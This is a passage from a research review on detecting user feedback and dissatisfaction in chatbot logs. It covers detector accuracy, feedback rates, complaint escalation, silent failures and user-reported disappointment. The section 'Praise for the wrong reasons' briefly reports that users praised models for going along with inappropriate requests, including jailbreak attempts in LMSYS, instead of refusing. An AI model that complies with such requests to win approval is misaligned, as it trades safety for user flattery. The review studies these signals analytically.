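Don-Yehiya and colleagues' released labels cover only the messages that contain feedback. For a harder test, Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. Two of the researchers independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 on all six labels. People seem to find it easier to recognise a complaint than to say what kind it is.

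The researchers also wrote a new prompt for GPT-4o-mini. The prompt phrases each class as a question, such as whether the user is rephrasing a concern, and lists messages that do and don't count. It also includes four worked examples. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had left such examples out of their prompt because the examples seemed to confuse Mixtral. GPT-4o-mini has to label every message after the first, including those without feedback.

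The table compares the new prompt with Don-Yehiya and colleagues' original, both run on GPT-4o-mini. The paper's appendix gives percentages, but readers can work out the counts because only certain whole numbers produce those percentages.

| Test | Prompt | Messages scored | Messages with feedback | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known feedback | Original | 116 | 107 | 84% | 45% |
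| Known feedback | New | 175 | 107 | 100% | 69% |
| Every message | Original | 251 | 211 | 76% | 27% |
| Every message | New | 274 | 184 | 61% | 36% |

The clearest improvement is on the 107 messages that Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already marked as feedback. GPT-4o-mini found 69% of them with the new prompt and 45% with the original. The improvement looks larger in the paper's accuracy figures, which rise from 41.4% to 81.1%, but only the new prompt's figure includes credit for messages correctly left unflagged, of which there were 68.

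When every message counted, both prompts had lower precision than flagging messages at random, which would on average match the share of messages that contained feedback. The new prompt's precision was 61%, compared with 67% for random flagging, and the original's was 76%, compared with 84%. A capable language model is unlikely to do worse than chance at this, so the scoring may have been faulty. For example, if the software matched a quotation to the wrong message, it would count a false alarm at that message and a miss at the right one.

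The accuracy figures also suggest a scoring problem. With the new prompt, GPT-4o-mini correctly judged whether a message contained feedback 41.6% of the time, but correctly judged whether it was positive, negative or neither 55.4% of the time. If both figures cover the same answers, the second can't be higher than the first, because any answer that is right in the three-way test is also right in the two-way test.

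The appendix shows that the two tests covered different messages. About 25% of the messages in the new prompt's three-way test contained feedback, compared with 67% in its two-way test. The three-way percentages also imply a total of roughly 3,200 messages, several times as many as the researchers labelled. For the original prompt, the share with feedback was 23% in one test and 84% in the other. These figures would nearly agree if the three-way calculation had swapped the human labels with the model's, but a swap wouldn't fully explain the new prompt's results. The recall on known feedback is therefore the most useful number in the comparison, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on whole conversations remains uncertain.

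### Why estimates of feedback differ so much

Liu and colleagues labeled feedback by hand, which avoids the detector's errors. Their labels suggest that feedback is extremely common. The table shows how many user messages contained feedback at each position in the conversation.

| User message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
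| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |
| All after the first | 106 of 148 (72%) | 165 of 179 (92%) |

The LMSYS figures can't represent LMSYS as a whole, because Liu and colleagues reused the conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had found feedback. The original annotator had found none in the other 146 conversations. If each of those had one follow-up message, feedback would make up 106 of 294 follow-ups, or 36%, and the share would be lower if they had more.

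Liu and colleagues chose only 34 WildChat conversations, though they did so at random, and nearly half of the follow-up messages came from the fifth message onwards. A few long conversations could therefore have a large effect on the total. Only 14 of the 179 follow-ups were labelled as containing no feedback, so very few could be counted as users simply moving on to another question.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports very different results for real conversations. It classifies 36.4% of later user messages as new requests, 30.5% as follow-ups with feedback and 33.1% as follow-ups without it. It only counts feedback that is concrete enough to act on, such as "Can the opening be a bit more inviting?" "Reflect on your response" doesn't count, although it may well come from a dissatisfied user.

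Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things:

| Source | What counts | Share | Counted among |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, by hand | Praise, complaints, corrections, rephrasing and requests for missing detail | 35% | Conversations with more than one exchange |
| Liu and colleagues, LMSYS | The same classes | 72% | Follow-up messages in conversations chosen for their feedback |
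| Liu and colleagues, WildChat | The same classes | 92% | Follow-up messages in 34 random conversations |
| *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* | Concrete feedback on an earlier reply | 30.5% | Follow-up messages |
| *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* | Any friction, with or without a remark by the user | 49.7% | Conversations |

The share of conversations that contain feedback isn't comparable to the share of messages that do, because a longer conversation has more chances to contain feedback. If each follow-up message has an independent 10% chance of containing feedback, a conversation with ten follow-ups has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of containing some. The rate per conversation can therefore rise just because people talk for longer.

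Users may also have become more willing to give feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared their sample with conversations from Hancock and colleagues' 2019 chatbot. They found 11 pieces of negative feedback in 100 of the older conversations, and their own sample had about 41 per 100. They suggest that people now expect more and talk to models more naturally. But Hancock and colleagues' users were paid to make small talk, which gives people less to correct than a request for code or an essay, so the different tasks may explain some of the increase.

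Much of the feedback also reflects one user's personal preferences. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted negative feedback with a newer model, Qwen3-30B. They then used Gemini 3 Flash to screen out personal preferences, which left only 47.9% of the feedback. A human annotator checked 165 of Gemini's decisions and judged 86.1% correct and 7.3% incorrect, but didn't know enough about the subject to judge the rest.

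Refusals don't seem to explain much of the negative feedback. From each collection, Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 replies that had drawn negative feedback, and as many that had drawn positive feedback or been picked at random. Refusals made up less than 3% of every group, and their share hardly differed between groups from the same collection. The groups came from the automatic detector, so they contain errors, but a large effect of refusals would probably still have shown up.

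### Friction in half of Claude conversations

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* reports friction in 49.7% of Claude conversations, all from two weeks in April and May 2026. A language model identified friction by answering a screening question about each conversation. Examples in the question included incorrect outputs, unmet expectations and failed attempts to reach the user's goal. A conversation can count as having friction without a complaint, for example if the user never notices a wrong answer or if a vague request leads to a string of clarifying questions.

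The user was the only source of friction in 19.4% of these cases, nearly always because the request was too vague. Claude was the only source in 38.6%, mostly because it couldn't do what the user wanted. In the remaining 42.0%, the user left something out and Claude misinterpreted the request. Claude therefore contributed to friction in about 40% of all conversations, and this figure is a better starting point for judging its replies than the 49.7% that had friction from any source.

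Users tried to fix the problem in 72.9% of conversations with friction, or about 36% of all conversations. This is close to Don-Yehiya and colleagues' figure of 35%, but the two measure different behaviour. For example, someone who pastes in the text of a web page that Claude couldn't open is trying to fix a problem, but few people would call that a complaint.

Conversations in which users criticized the model often ended well. When users challenged its reasoning, the friction was productive in 81.5% of conversations, meaning that it led to a better answer or a clearer understanding. The figure was 76.8% when they corrected a factual error. Rewording a request was less successful. A developer who treats every correction as a sign of failure would therefore misjudge many successful conversations.

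The accuracy of these labels is hard to judge. For each characteristic they wanted to label, the researchers compared their own labels with Claude Haiku 4.5's on ten WildChat conversations. Agreement started at 56%, and they revised the prompts until it reached 100%. They revised and tested the prompts on the same ten conversations, so the final score is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. Even on ten fresh conversations, a classifier that is right 75% of the time would get a perfect score about once in 18 attempts. The researchers also ran the prompts on 10,000 more conversations, but checked only whether the labels varied, not whether they were correct.

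### Follow-up questions to a search engine

People who use a conversational search engine often refine their question instead of commenting on the answer. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction*, studied follow-up queries on Cue:, Naver's Korean search engine. From 250 exchanges in a lab study, they derived 18 patterns. Seven are reasons for continuing, such as wanting to verify the answer, and eleven are actions, such as replacing a search condition or criticising the answer.

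They put the patterns into a prompt for GPT-4, then improved it by asking GPT-4 to explain its mistakes and adding one example for each explanation. When tested on 247 other exchanges from the lab, GPT-4 identified the reason correctly in 74.39% and the action in 71.11%. Instructions in English worked better than instructions in Korean, even though the exchanges were in Korean.

Kim and colleagues then used the classifier on 2,061 exchanges from the live service. Eight trained evaluators, not the users, rated the search engine's answers. Ratings were lower when users clarified what they were looking for, excluded or replaced a condition, or reacted to the answer. But users who asked for additional information generally seemed satisfied with the answers they had received.

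Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat requests for clarification as negative feedback, which calls for caution. A detector will overstate dissatisfaction if it can't distinguish users who ask because the answer lacked information from users who are curious to know more.

The live results are less certain than the lab results. GPT-4 failed to assign an action to almost 20% of the live exchanges, and the researchers noticed that it had more trouble with live exchanges than with lab ones. They had also removed 239 exchanges in which the evaluators either couldn't tell what the user wanted or thought the engine had failed completely. The exchanges judged complete failures probably contained some of the clearest complaints.

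### Scoring a whole conversation

SPUR, the method in which GPT-4 writes its own criteria for satisfaction, gives each conversation a single score. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 derive the criteria from conversations with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, including some from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. GPT-4 couldn't read all the reasons for the ratings at once, so it read them in batches and revised its lists of criteria after each one.

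For a new conversation, GPT-4 checks each of the ten signs of satisfaction and ten signs of dissatisfaction. A sign that is absent scores 0. If the sign is present, GPT-4 rates its likely effect on the user from 1 to 10. The final score is

*R* = (sum of the satisfaction ratings) − (sum of the dissatisfaction ratings)

so it can range from −100 to 100. Suppose a user thanks the assistant (6), asks an interested follow-up question (4) and rephrases one request twice (8). The score is 6 + 4 − 8 = 2. A developer can see which signs produced it, which isn't possible with a score based on embeddings.

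Lin and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4 two labelled conversations instead of the list of signs. This worked worse, apparently because the examples biased its decisions and covered too few of the ways people show satisfaction. Examples had caused problems for Mixtral too, but they were part of the prompt that helped GPT-4o-mini. Since examples don't always help, developers need to test them on their own model and data.

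Later studies that used SPUR for comparison got weaker results. In *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval*, SPUR's accuracy was between 48% and 56% on three collections of task-oriented dialogue. The researchers had counted scores near zero as a third, neutral class, which SPUR wasn't designed for. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on single replies that users had rated themselves. It reached an F1 of 0.30 on the dissatisfying replies, and the study's best method, which used each person's earlier ratings, reached 0.37. But these methods had to judge each reply without seeing the user's next message, so they couldn't use the kind of evidence that SPUR's criteria describe.

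### Frustration in one-word answers

Prompted models have particular trouble when users say very little. In *Does the Voice Matter?*, Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) tested five models on telephone follow-up calls between an automated clinician and eye patients. These calls are much narrower in scope than open-domain chat, but the patients were real, and about 59% of their turns were one or two words long.

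Three annotators listened to 150 turns from six calls and judged half of the turns frustrated. Each model classified every turn twice, once from the transcript and once from the audio. The table shows each model's balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%, and how many of the 21 frustrated one-word turns it identified.

| Model | Accuracy, transcript | Accuracy, audio | One-word turns caught, transcript | One-word turns caught, audio |
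|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.7% | 71.3% | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.0% | 67.3% | 2 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.7% | 64.0% | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 65.3% | 52.7% | 2 | 8 |
| Voxtral Mini 3B | 66.0% | 52.7% | 2 | 0 |

A classifier given only the number of words in each turn reached 58.0%, which makes the transcript scores less impressive. On a larger set of 30 calls, each model detected only 3 or 4 of 39 frustrated one-word turns from the transcript. In a test of three of the models on the six calls, adding the automated clinician's previous question raised the number detected from 2 of 21 to between 3 and 5.

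Part of the problem is that the models had only transcripts, while the annotators could hear the patients. In two calls, patients answered similar questions with the words "Some of the time", and the annotators judged only one of the patients frustrated. A detector given only those words could not classify both correctly. Detecting flat answers in text chat is similarly hard, and there is no recording to check.

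Audio can help, but in these tests the benefit depended on the prompt. Across the 30 calls, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 23 of the 39 frustrated one-word turns when Michael and colleagues prompted it to consider how the patient spoke. It also wrongly flagged 77 other one-word turns, so 23% of its flags on one-word turns were right. With the same instructions they used for transcripts, it caught only 4 of the 39.

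*Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) reports a similar weakness in eight voice models. Seven of them recognised strong acted anger, but none reported mild frustration in the voice unless the words expressed it too. In the two models whose internal activity the researchers could inspect, traces of the frustrated tone faded before the model answered. The voices were synthetic, so frustration in real speakers may be easier or harder to recognise.

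Newer models aren't necessarily better at detecting frustration in speech. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is due to replace the two Gemini 2.5 models, did about as well as they did on the transcripts. But from the audio of the 30 calls, it detected only 4 of the 39 frustrated one-word turns, compared with 9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A service that relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro to detect frustrated patients would miss many more of them after the upgrade, even if its transcript scores stayed the same.

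## How often does a bad reply draw a complaint?

Even a perfect complaint detector can measure the quality of a bot's replies only if users tend to complain about bad replies and not about good ones. In a study of Chirpy Cardinal, See and Manning found that most users didn't complain immediately after a bad reply.

### Errors and reactions in Chirpy Cardinal

See and Manning drew a control set of 100 random exchanges with the bot's neural model. Complaints are rare in a random sample, so they added 100 exchanges for each of their eight types of dissatisfaction, making 900 in all. An expert read each conversation up to the bot's reply and marked any errors in that reply. The expert didn't see how the user responded, because a complaint would have drawn attention to the error behind it.

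| Error | Example | Share of control set |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the user | The user says "alexa play music", and the bot asks about live concerts | 20% |
| Hallucination | The user gets only as far as "well i", and the bot asks what kind of sandwich it was | 17% |
| Logical error | The user is visiting grandma tomorrow, and the bot is sorry to hear it | 15% |
| Redundant question | The user played with a sister today, and the bot asks if they have one | 12% |
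| Unclear | "I like to read, watch movies, do any sports?" | 12% |
| Repetition | The user doesn't know their plans for today, and the bot asks for them again | 6% |
| Insult | The user did nothing today, and the bot asks why they don't get a job | 1% |
| Any of these | | 53% |

The bot was unlikely to reply well when the user's words were unclear or the user had already complained. Even in the 69 exchanges with neither problem, 46.4% of replies contained an error.

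These figures depend on the annotator. A second team member also marked 122 of the exchanges. The two annotators' agreement on whether the reply contained any error was 0.68, on a scale similar to kappa, when both found the user's words clear, and 0.08 when at least one found them unclear.

Users expressed dissatisfaction immediately after 8 of the 53 faulty replies in the control set, or 15%. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 27%. These eight may include an ordinary goodbye, because See and Manning count stop requests as dissatisfaction. Some users responded to an error by helping the chatbot. One explained that to clean a room, "you pick things up and put them away".

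The paper doesn't report how many of the other 47 replies, which had no errors, drew a dissatisfied response. If the detector's overall rate of 11.56% applies to the control set, about 12 replies in the set did, and about four of those were error-free, or 8 to 9% of the 47. On these rough figures, halving the number of faulty replies would lower the dissatisfaction rate only from 12% to about 10%. A developer tracking that rate could easily miss a large improvement.

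### Which errors draw which complaints

For each type of dissatisfaction, See and Manning combined the control set with the 100 examples of that type. They used logistic regression to estimate how much each error changed the odds of that type when the other problems stayed the same. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

The regression coefficient for repetition and stop requests is 1.34, which means the odds of a stop request are 3.8 times as high after a repetitive reply (*e*^1.34 = 3.8). If a user would otherwise have a 3% chance of asking to stop, a repetitive reply corresponds to a chance of about 10.6%, because the odds go from 0.031 (3/97) to 0.118.

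Dissatisfaction is far more common in these samples than in real conversations, but this shouldn't distort the odds ratios much. Adding extra stop requests raises the odds by about the same factor for repetitive replies as for other replies, so the odds ratio barely changes.

The table shows the odds ratios that were statistically significant.

| Error in the reply | Responses more likely afterwards (odds ratio) |
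|---|---|
| Repetition | Offensive (5.1), Stop (3.8), Negative navigation (3.4), Repetition (2.9), Clarification (2.8), Privacy (2.4) |
| Redundant question | Repetition (2.9) |
| Unclear | Clarification (3.7), Negative navigation (2.2) |
| Hallucination | Misheard (2.6) |
| Ignoring the user | Misheard (2.7) |
| Logical error | None |
| Insult | Criticism (3.7), Negative navigation (2.9) |

Users tolerated repetition least, since it raised the odds of six of the eight types of dissatisfaction. Unclear and insulting replies made users more likely to ask to leave the topic, but had no significant effect on requests to end the conversation. A developer who counted only stop requests would miss the effect of these replies. See and Manning treat both kinds of request as ways of ending the conversation, which hides this difference.

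Logical errors didn't predict any type of dissatisfaction. See and Manning suggest that these errors are less likely to disrupt a conversation because they tend to occur in replies that are otherwise on topic. The labels may also be too unreliable to show an effect, since the two annotators agreed less on logical errors (0.17) than on any other kind of error.

Some of the weaker results may be due to chance. Of the 56 tests (seven errors by eight types), thirteen were significant, but about three would look significant even if errors had no effect. The link between insults and requests to change the subject was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the control set contained only one insult.

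Users who were fooling around may also have caused some of the repetition linked to offensive remarks, because the bot often repeated a question when the user's first answer was unclear or negative.

### Complaints about good replies

Of the 100 complaints about repetition, 28 followed a reply in which the annotator had found no error. Those users may still have been right, because the annotator saw only the current discussion with the neural model, and these discussions averaged 2.75 bot turns. The user may have remembered an earlier part of the conversation, or even a conversation with a different Alexa Prize bot.

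Noise can also lead to complaints. When the user's words were unclear in the transcript, the odds that they would complain of being misheard in their next response were 3.7 times as high, even with the bot's errors held constant. A bot whose users have noisier homes could therefore get more complaints than an equally good bot whose users have quieter ones.

Privacy objections had little to do with errors and depended more on the subject and the person. They were rare for every subject, but most common when the bot asked about feelings or life in quarantine. People were more comfortable discussing their hobbies than their weekend plans. They also objected less to questions about pets, children, siblings and friends than to those about partners and older relatives. The bot asked about these people and animals only after the user had mentioned them, so the user had already shown some willingness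 to discuss them.

A developer could lower the rate of privacy objections by removing questions about feelings. But See and Manning included them to make the bot more empathetic, so a lower rate would not show that the conversations had improved.

Users' offensive remarks were also largely unrelated to whether the reply contained an error, apart from the link with repetition. Curious users can make such remarks to test a bot, however well it is replying.

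### One failure, several complaints

Users who had already expressed dissatisfaction in a conversation were more likely to do so again. Their odds of criticising the bot were 5.5 times those of other users. The odds ratios were 4.1 for asking to stop, 3.6 for offensive remarks and 3.0 for privacy objections. These users were more likely to react in all four ways after a faulty reply, but offensive remarks were the only reaction that was more likely after a good one.

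See and Manning conclude that dissatisfaction escalates when the bot doesn't address it. The neural model made this worse, because the odds that it would ignore the user were 5.9 times as high if the user had already complained. Suppose a bot asks about the user's weekend twice, and the user says "you just asked me that". The complaint doesn't match any of the bot's patterns, so the model asks who else is going. The user says "you're not listening" and then "stop". All three dissatisfied responses started with one repeated question. If the bot had apologised after the first complaint and moved on, there might have been only one.

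The complaint rate therefore depends on how well a bot handles complaints as well as how often it causes them. To find out how many conversations went wrong, a developer can count just the first complaint in each. Counting every complaint gives a better idea of how annoyed users became.

The pattern may also arise because some people complain more readily than others, which would produce repeated complaints even if nobody's annoyance grew. To test for escalation, a developer could have the bot apologise to a random half of the users who complain and carry on as usual with the rest. If the users who got no apology then complained more than those who did, escalation would be the likely reason.

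People also become more negative when a physical robot keeps making mistakes. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) describes 13 interactions in which a robot made two to four errors. In seven of them, people spoke more negatively after the later errors, and some jeered at the robot or speculated about what it would get wrong next.

### How common is silence?

In the same robot study, 97.67% of errors drew some visible or audible reaction, but people volunteered information about the error in only 58.14% of cases. A chat log contains only what users type, so it may show no reaction from someone who was visibly annoyed.

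Early figures for text chatbots seem to show that users ignored most errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an older sample for comparison, made up of 100 conversations with Hancock and colleagues' 2019 chatbot. It contained 48 errors but only 11 pieces of feedback. Petrak and colleagues, who labelled the sample, report 46 errors, of which users ignored 35.

But users stay silent less often than this sample suggests. Petrak and colleagues first searched the collection for messages that resembled known complaints. They then drew one sample from the conversations with such messages and another from the rest. The 46 errors and 11 pieces of feedback come only from the second sample.

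| | Conversations with complaint-like messages | Other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the collection | 26.6% | 73.4% |
| Errors found in 100 conversations | 92 | 46 |
| Errors the user ignored | 4 | 35 |
| Errors that drew feedback | 88 | 11 |

Weighting the two samples by their share of the collection gives about 58 errors per 100 conversations, of which about 31 drew feedback. Users of this chatbot therefore reacted to more than half of its errors. This weakens Don-Yehiya and colleagues' argument that feedback has become much more common, since their figure for newer conversations, 41 per 100, is not much higher than 31.

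The errors that users ignored are also less certain. Petrak and colleagues' annotators could see how the user responded, and they often disagreed about what counted as an error when there was no complaint to guide them. In conversations with bots, their chance-corrected agreement on errors was 0.91 in the sample with complaint-like messages and 0.40 in the other sample.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, looked for silent failures in 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged a problem in 62,557 of them. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and 9% were mixed.

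Many of these users had no chance to object, because 63% of all the conversations contained only one user message. Among failed conversations with more than one user message, the share with no overt sign drops to 50%. Some of the failures may also not be real, since Potts and Sudhof checked the labels mainly by comparing two language models, not by asking users. The most common kind of silent failure was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves without getting what they needed. It is hard to distinguish from a satisfied user leaving.

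Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models to see whether they still fail without drawing complaints. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. They report that most of the remaining failures were invisible, but no user read the new answers, so nobody could have complained.

### Why users don't complain

For *Feedback by Design*, researchers interviewed 16 people about what they do when an assistant gets something wrong. Eleven regularly used assistants for complex work such as coding and research, and five mostly asked simpler questions. The researchers identified four barriers to good feedback:

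- **Common ground.** The assistant loses track of the goal, and the user gives up instead of steering it back.
- **Verifiability.** Checking an answer takes effort, so the user skims it and may never notice the mistake.
- **Communication.** The user can tell that something is wrong but can't put it into words.
- **Informativeness.** The user says too little for the assistant to correct itself, as in "try again".

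These barriers leave different traces in a chat log. A detector can find a repeated request, but when someone starts a new chat, the log contains an unfinished conversation and what looks like a fresh request. Several participants accepted a poor answer and fixed it themselves, which leaves no trace.

One participant stops giving feedback once the assistant has got basic things wrong more than twice. If many people do this, a very bad assistant could get fewer complaints than a mediocre one. This is the opposite of the escalation that See and Manning describe, although some users could give up while others escalate. People using an assistant for work can switch to another one or do the task themselves, whereas someone chatting to a smart speaker may have nothing else to do and so keep arguing.

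Four of the five less experienced participants hadn't known they could give feedback, and some pointed out that ChatGPT had never asked for it. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common each reason is, but they suggest that users' silence often has little to do with whether they are satisfied.

The researchers also built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface that lets users highlight and comment on parts of a reply and can help them explain what is wrong. Twenty people completed one writing task with it and another with ordinary ChatGPT. They gave more and better feedback through FeedbackGPT, although the researchers had not changed the model's weights. A developer who added such tools could see complaints rise without any change in the quality of the replies.

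### Praise for the wrong reasons

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' automatically extracted data contained about 15 times as much negative feedback as praise. They point out that correcting a model may get the user a better answer, while thanking it has little practical benefit.

Users sometimes praise a model for behaviour that its developer would want to prevent. Liu and colleagues compared user requests that led to praise, requests that led to criticism, and random requests. They took 1,000 of each from LMSYS and 1,000 of each from WildChat, then scored them with software that rates toxicity. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. In the examples the researchers read, users tended to praise the model for going along with inappropriate requests instead of refusing.

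In LMSYS, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts at jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules). Some of the praise was therefore a way to manipulate the model into continuing. LMSYS requests that led to praise also had the lowest average quality of the three groups, based on criteria such as how specific and complex a request is. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise had the highest average quality, perhaps because users were pleased to get good answers to difficult questions.

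The differences in toxicity were small, and the detector that sorted the requests was unreliable, so most praise may well be sincere. But a developer who treats praise as a sign of quality needs to check what the user was praising.

### Comparing two bots

Users differ in how readily they complain, so the worse of two bots can have the lower complaint rate. Suppose bot A is popular with programmers, who complain about 40% of bad replies, while bot B's users are new to chatbots and complain about only 12%. Both groups also complain about 1% of good replies.

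| | Bot A | Bot B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bad replies | 100 | 200 |
| Complaints about bad replies | 40 | 24 |
| Complaints about good replies | 9 | 8 |
| Complaint rate | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Bot B gives twice as many bad replies but gets about a third fewer complaints.

Real users can differ by even more than this. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to rate how skilfully people used ChatGPT in about 21,000 WildChat conversations. Something went wrong in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations and 24% of the least skilled users', partly because skilled users attempted harder tasks. Of those conversations, the failure was visible in 59% for the most skilled users and 12% for the least skilled. Visible failures therefore occurred in about 38% of all conversations with the most skilled users and 3% with the least skilled. They were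 about 13 times as common among the most skilled users, while failures overall were less than 3 times as common.

Skilled users' failures were still more likely to be visible after Potts and Sudhof controlled for conversation length, task difficulty and subject. This result is partly circular, because the model rated users' skill from the same conversations and treated refining or questioning replies as a sign of skill. Still, it shows how much a complaint rate could change if a bot attracted a different kind of user.

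The complaint rate *r* depends on the share of bad replies (*e*), the chance that users complain about a bad reply (*a*), and the chance that they complain about a good one (*b*).

*r* = *e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *b*

For bot A, this gives 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.049, or 4.9%. A developer can estimate *a* and *b* by checking a random sample of replies by hand, preferably without seeing the users' responses. While both stay the same, changes in the complaint rate show whether the share of bad replies is rising or falling. This works poorly if *a* and *b* are close, as they seem to be for Chirpy Cardinal, because even a large change in quality then has little effect on the complaint rate.

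The complaint rates of two bots are much safer to compare if the developer randomly assigns similar users to them, as Amazon did in the Alexa Prize. Differences in politeness, skill and background noise then average out over enough conversations. The same method works for two versions of one bot if they run at the same time with the same interface. The developer also has to use the same complaint detector for both and check that it is equally accurate on each.

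Random assignment doesn't make the bots' errors equally noticeable. Suppose a new version repeats itself less but gives more plausible but false answers. Complaints would probably fall even if the total number of bad replies stayed the same, because users object strongly to repetition and often miss false answers. The developer would have to check a sample of replies from both versions to find out whether the number of bad replies had changed.

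## Do detectors and outside judges agree with the users themselves?

Researchers trained and tested most of the detectors described so far on labels from annotators, who read a message and judged how the user felt. Some newer studies use a language model instead of annotators. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), the figures for "human satisfaction" come from a model that graded the assistant's replies, and nobody asked the users themselves. People who reviewed the grades agreed with more than 87% of them.

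A few studies compare third-party judgements, made by someone who read or heard the conversation afterwards, with first-party judgements, made by the user who took part in it.

### Asking users which replies disappointed them

For *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited adults through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Participants looked through the past 30 days of their ChatGPT history and shared conversations that contained a disappointing reply. They marked each such reply, rated their dissatisfaction from 1 to 10 and explained it. They also marked the later message, if any, in which they had tried to fix the problem.

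The researchers kept only conversations with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and dropped those that participants barely remembered or had held for fun. This left 377 disappointing replies from 94 people, mostly about practical tasks such as writing and programming. The table shows what participants did after these replies. One message could count under more than one heading.

| What the user did next | Share |
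|---|---|
| Spelled out the request in more detail | 38.4% |
| Made no attempt to fix the problem | 34.4% |
| Pointed out, corrected or queried an error | 15.3% |
| Repeated the request or asked for more | 9.4% |
| Changed the task | 2.5% |

A detector that flagged only remarks about the bot's mistakes would have missed about 85% of these reactions. The most common reaction looks like an ordinary instruction. In the paper's example, a user who dislikes a suggested dinner menu asks for a healthy one with tomatoes.

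Participants who said they knew a lot about language models pointed out errors about three times as often as those who said they knew little (18.7% vs. 6.1% of reactions). Potts and Sudhof found a similar difference in chat logs.

Kim and colleagues paid participants £6 for two conversations with at least one disappointing reply each, plus 75p for every further reply they marked as disappointing. The data therefore can't show how often ChatGPT disappoints people. Some participants may have marked replies that hardly bothered them, while others may have stopped marking once they had earned the basic fee.

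### Detecting dissatisfaction that users reported

Saito, Numaya and colleagues used the English part of this dataset for *Beyond Fluent Responses*, which gave them 824 user messages from 107 conversations. The detectors had to find the 147 messages (17.8%) that came straight after a reply the user had marked as disappointing.

The researchers tested each detector on four inputs: the bot's reply alone, the user's next message alone, both, or the user's previous and next messages. The table shows AUPRC for some of the methods. Random guessing scores 0.18. The last row is an anomaly detector, trained without the dissatisfaction labels.

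| Method | Bot's reply | User's message | Reply and message | Previous and current messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, fine-tuned | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| BERT-mini, fine-tuned | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.1, no examples | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.1, two examples | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

BERT-small did almost as well using only the bot's reply as it did using only the user's reaction to it, and using both didn't help. It may therefore have learned something other than how people express displeasure.

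BERT may have learned to recognise particular conversations. The researchers divided the data by message, so messages from one conversation could appear in both the training and test sets. For example, if a participant had marked most of the replies in a conversation about tax forms, BERT could have learned to flag anything about tax forms. The researchers point out that each input contained at most one earlier message, which limits this kind of leakage but doesn't rule it out. GPT-5.1 didn't have this advantage because it was given at most two examples.

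The scoring probably put GPT-5.1 at a disadvantage too. AUPRC measures how well a detector ranks messages by their likelihood of expressing dissatisfaction. BERT gave each message a probability, but the published prompt called for only a yes or no from GPT-5.1. By the usual calculation, a yes-or-no detector scores about 0.26 if it catches 60% of the dissatisfied messages and 31% of the messages it flags are correct. That is a poor detector, but the gap between 0.26 and 0.33 doesn't show that a small BERT model is better than GPT-5.1 at recognizing users' dissatisfaction.

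### When context helps and when it misleads

When GPT-5.1 was also given the bot's reply, its score fell from 0.26 to 0.20, barely better than guessing. In one case, the bot explained how to write the search function for a website, and the user answered with a single line of code, "displaySearchResults(results)". The user hadn't marked the reply as disappointing. GPT-5.1 classified the message correctly when given it alone, but labelled it dissatisfied when also given the reply, which the message didn't follow from.

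Saito and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 mistook ordinary changes of topic for displeasure. Their prompt may have contributed to this, because they instructed the model to flag anyone who "might be feeling dissatisfied", even without explicit words. Seeing the reply can give a model looking for possible dissatisfaction many more reasons to suspect it.

The user's previous message was more useful, at least for the anomaly detector. The detector converts each input into an embedding and checks how isolated it is compared with its nearest neighbours.

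To find out why, the researchers compared 30 dissatisfied messages that stood out more with the previous message included and 24 that stood out with or without it. The first group averaged 10.4 words and the second 27.6, so context seems to help when the message itself contains little information.

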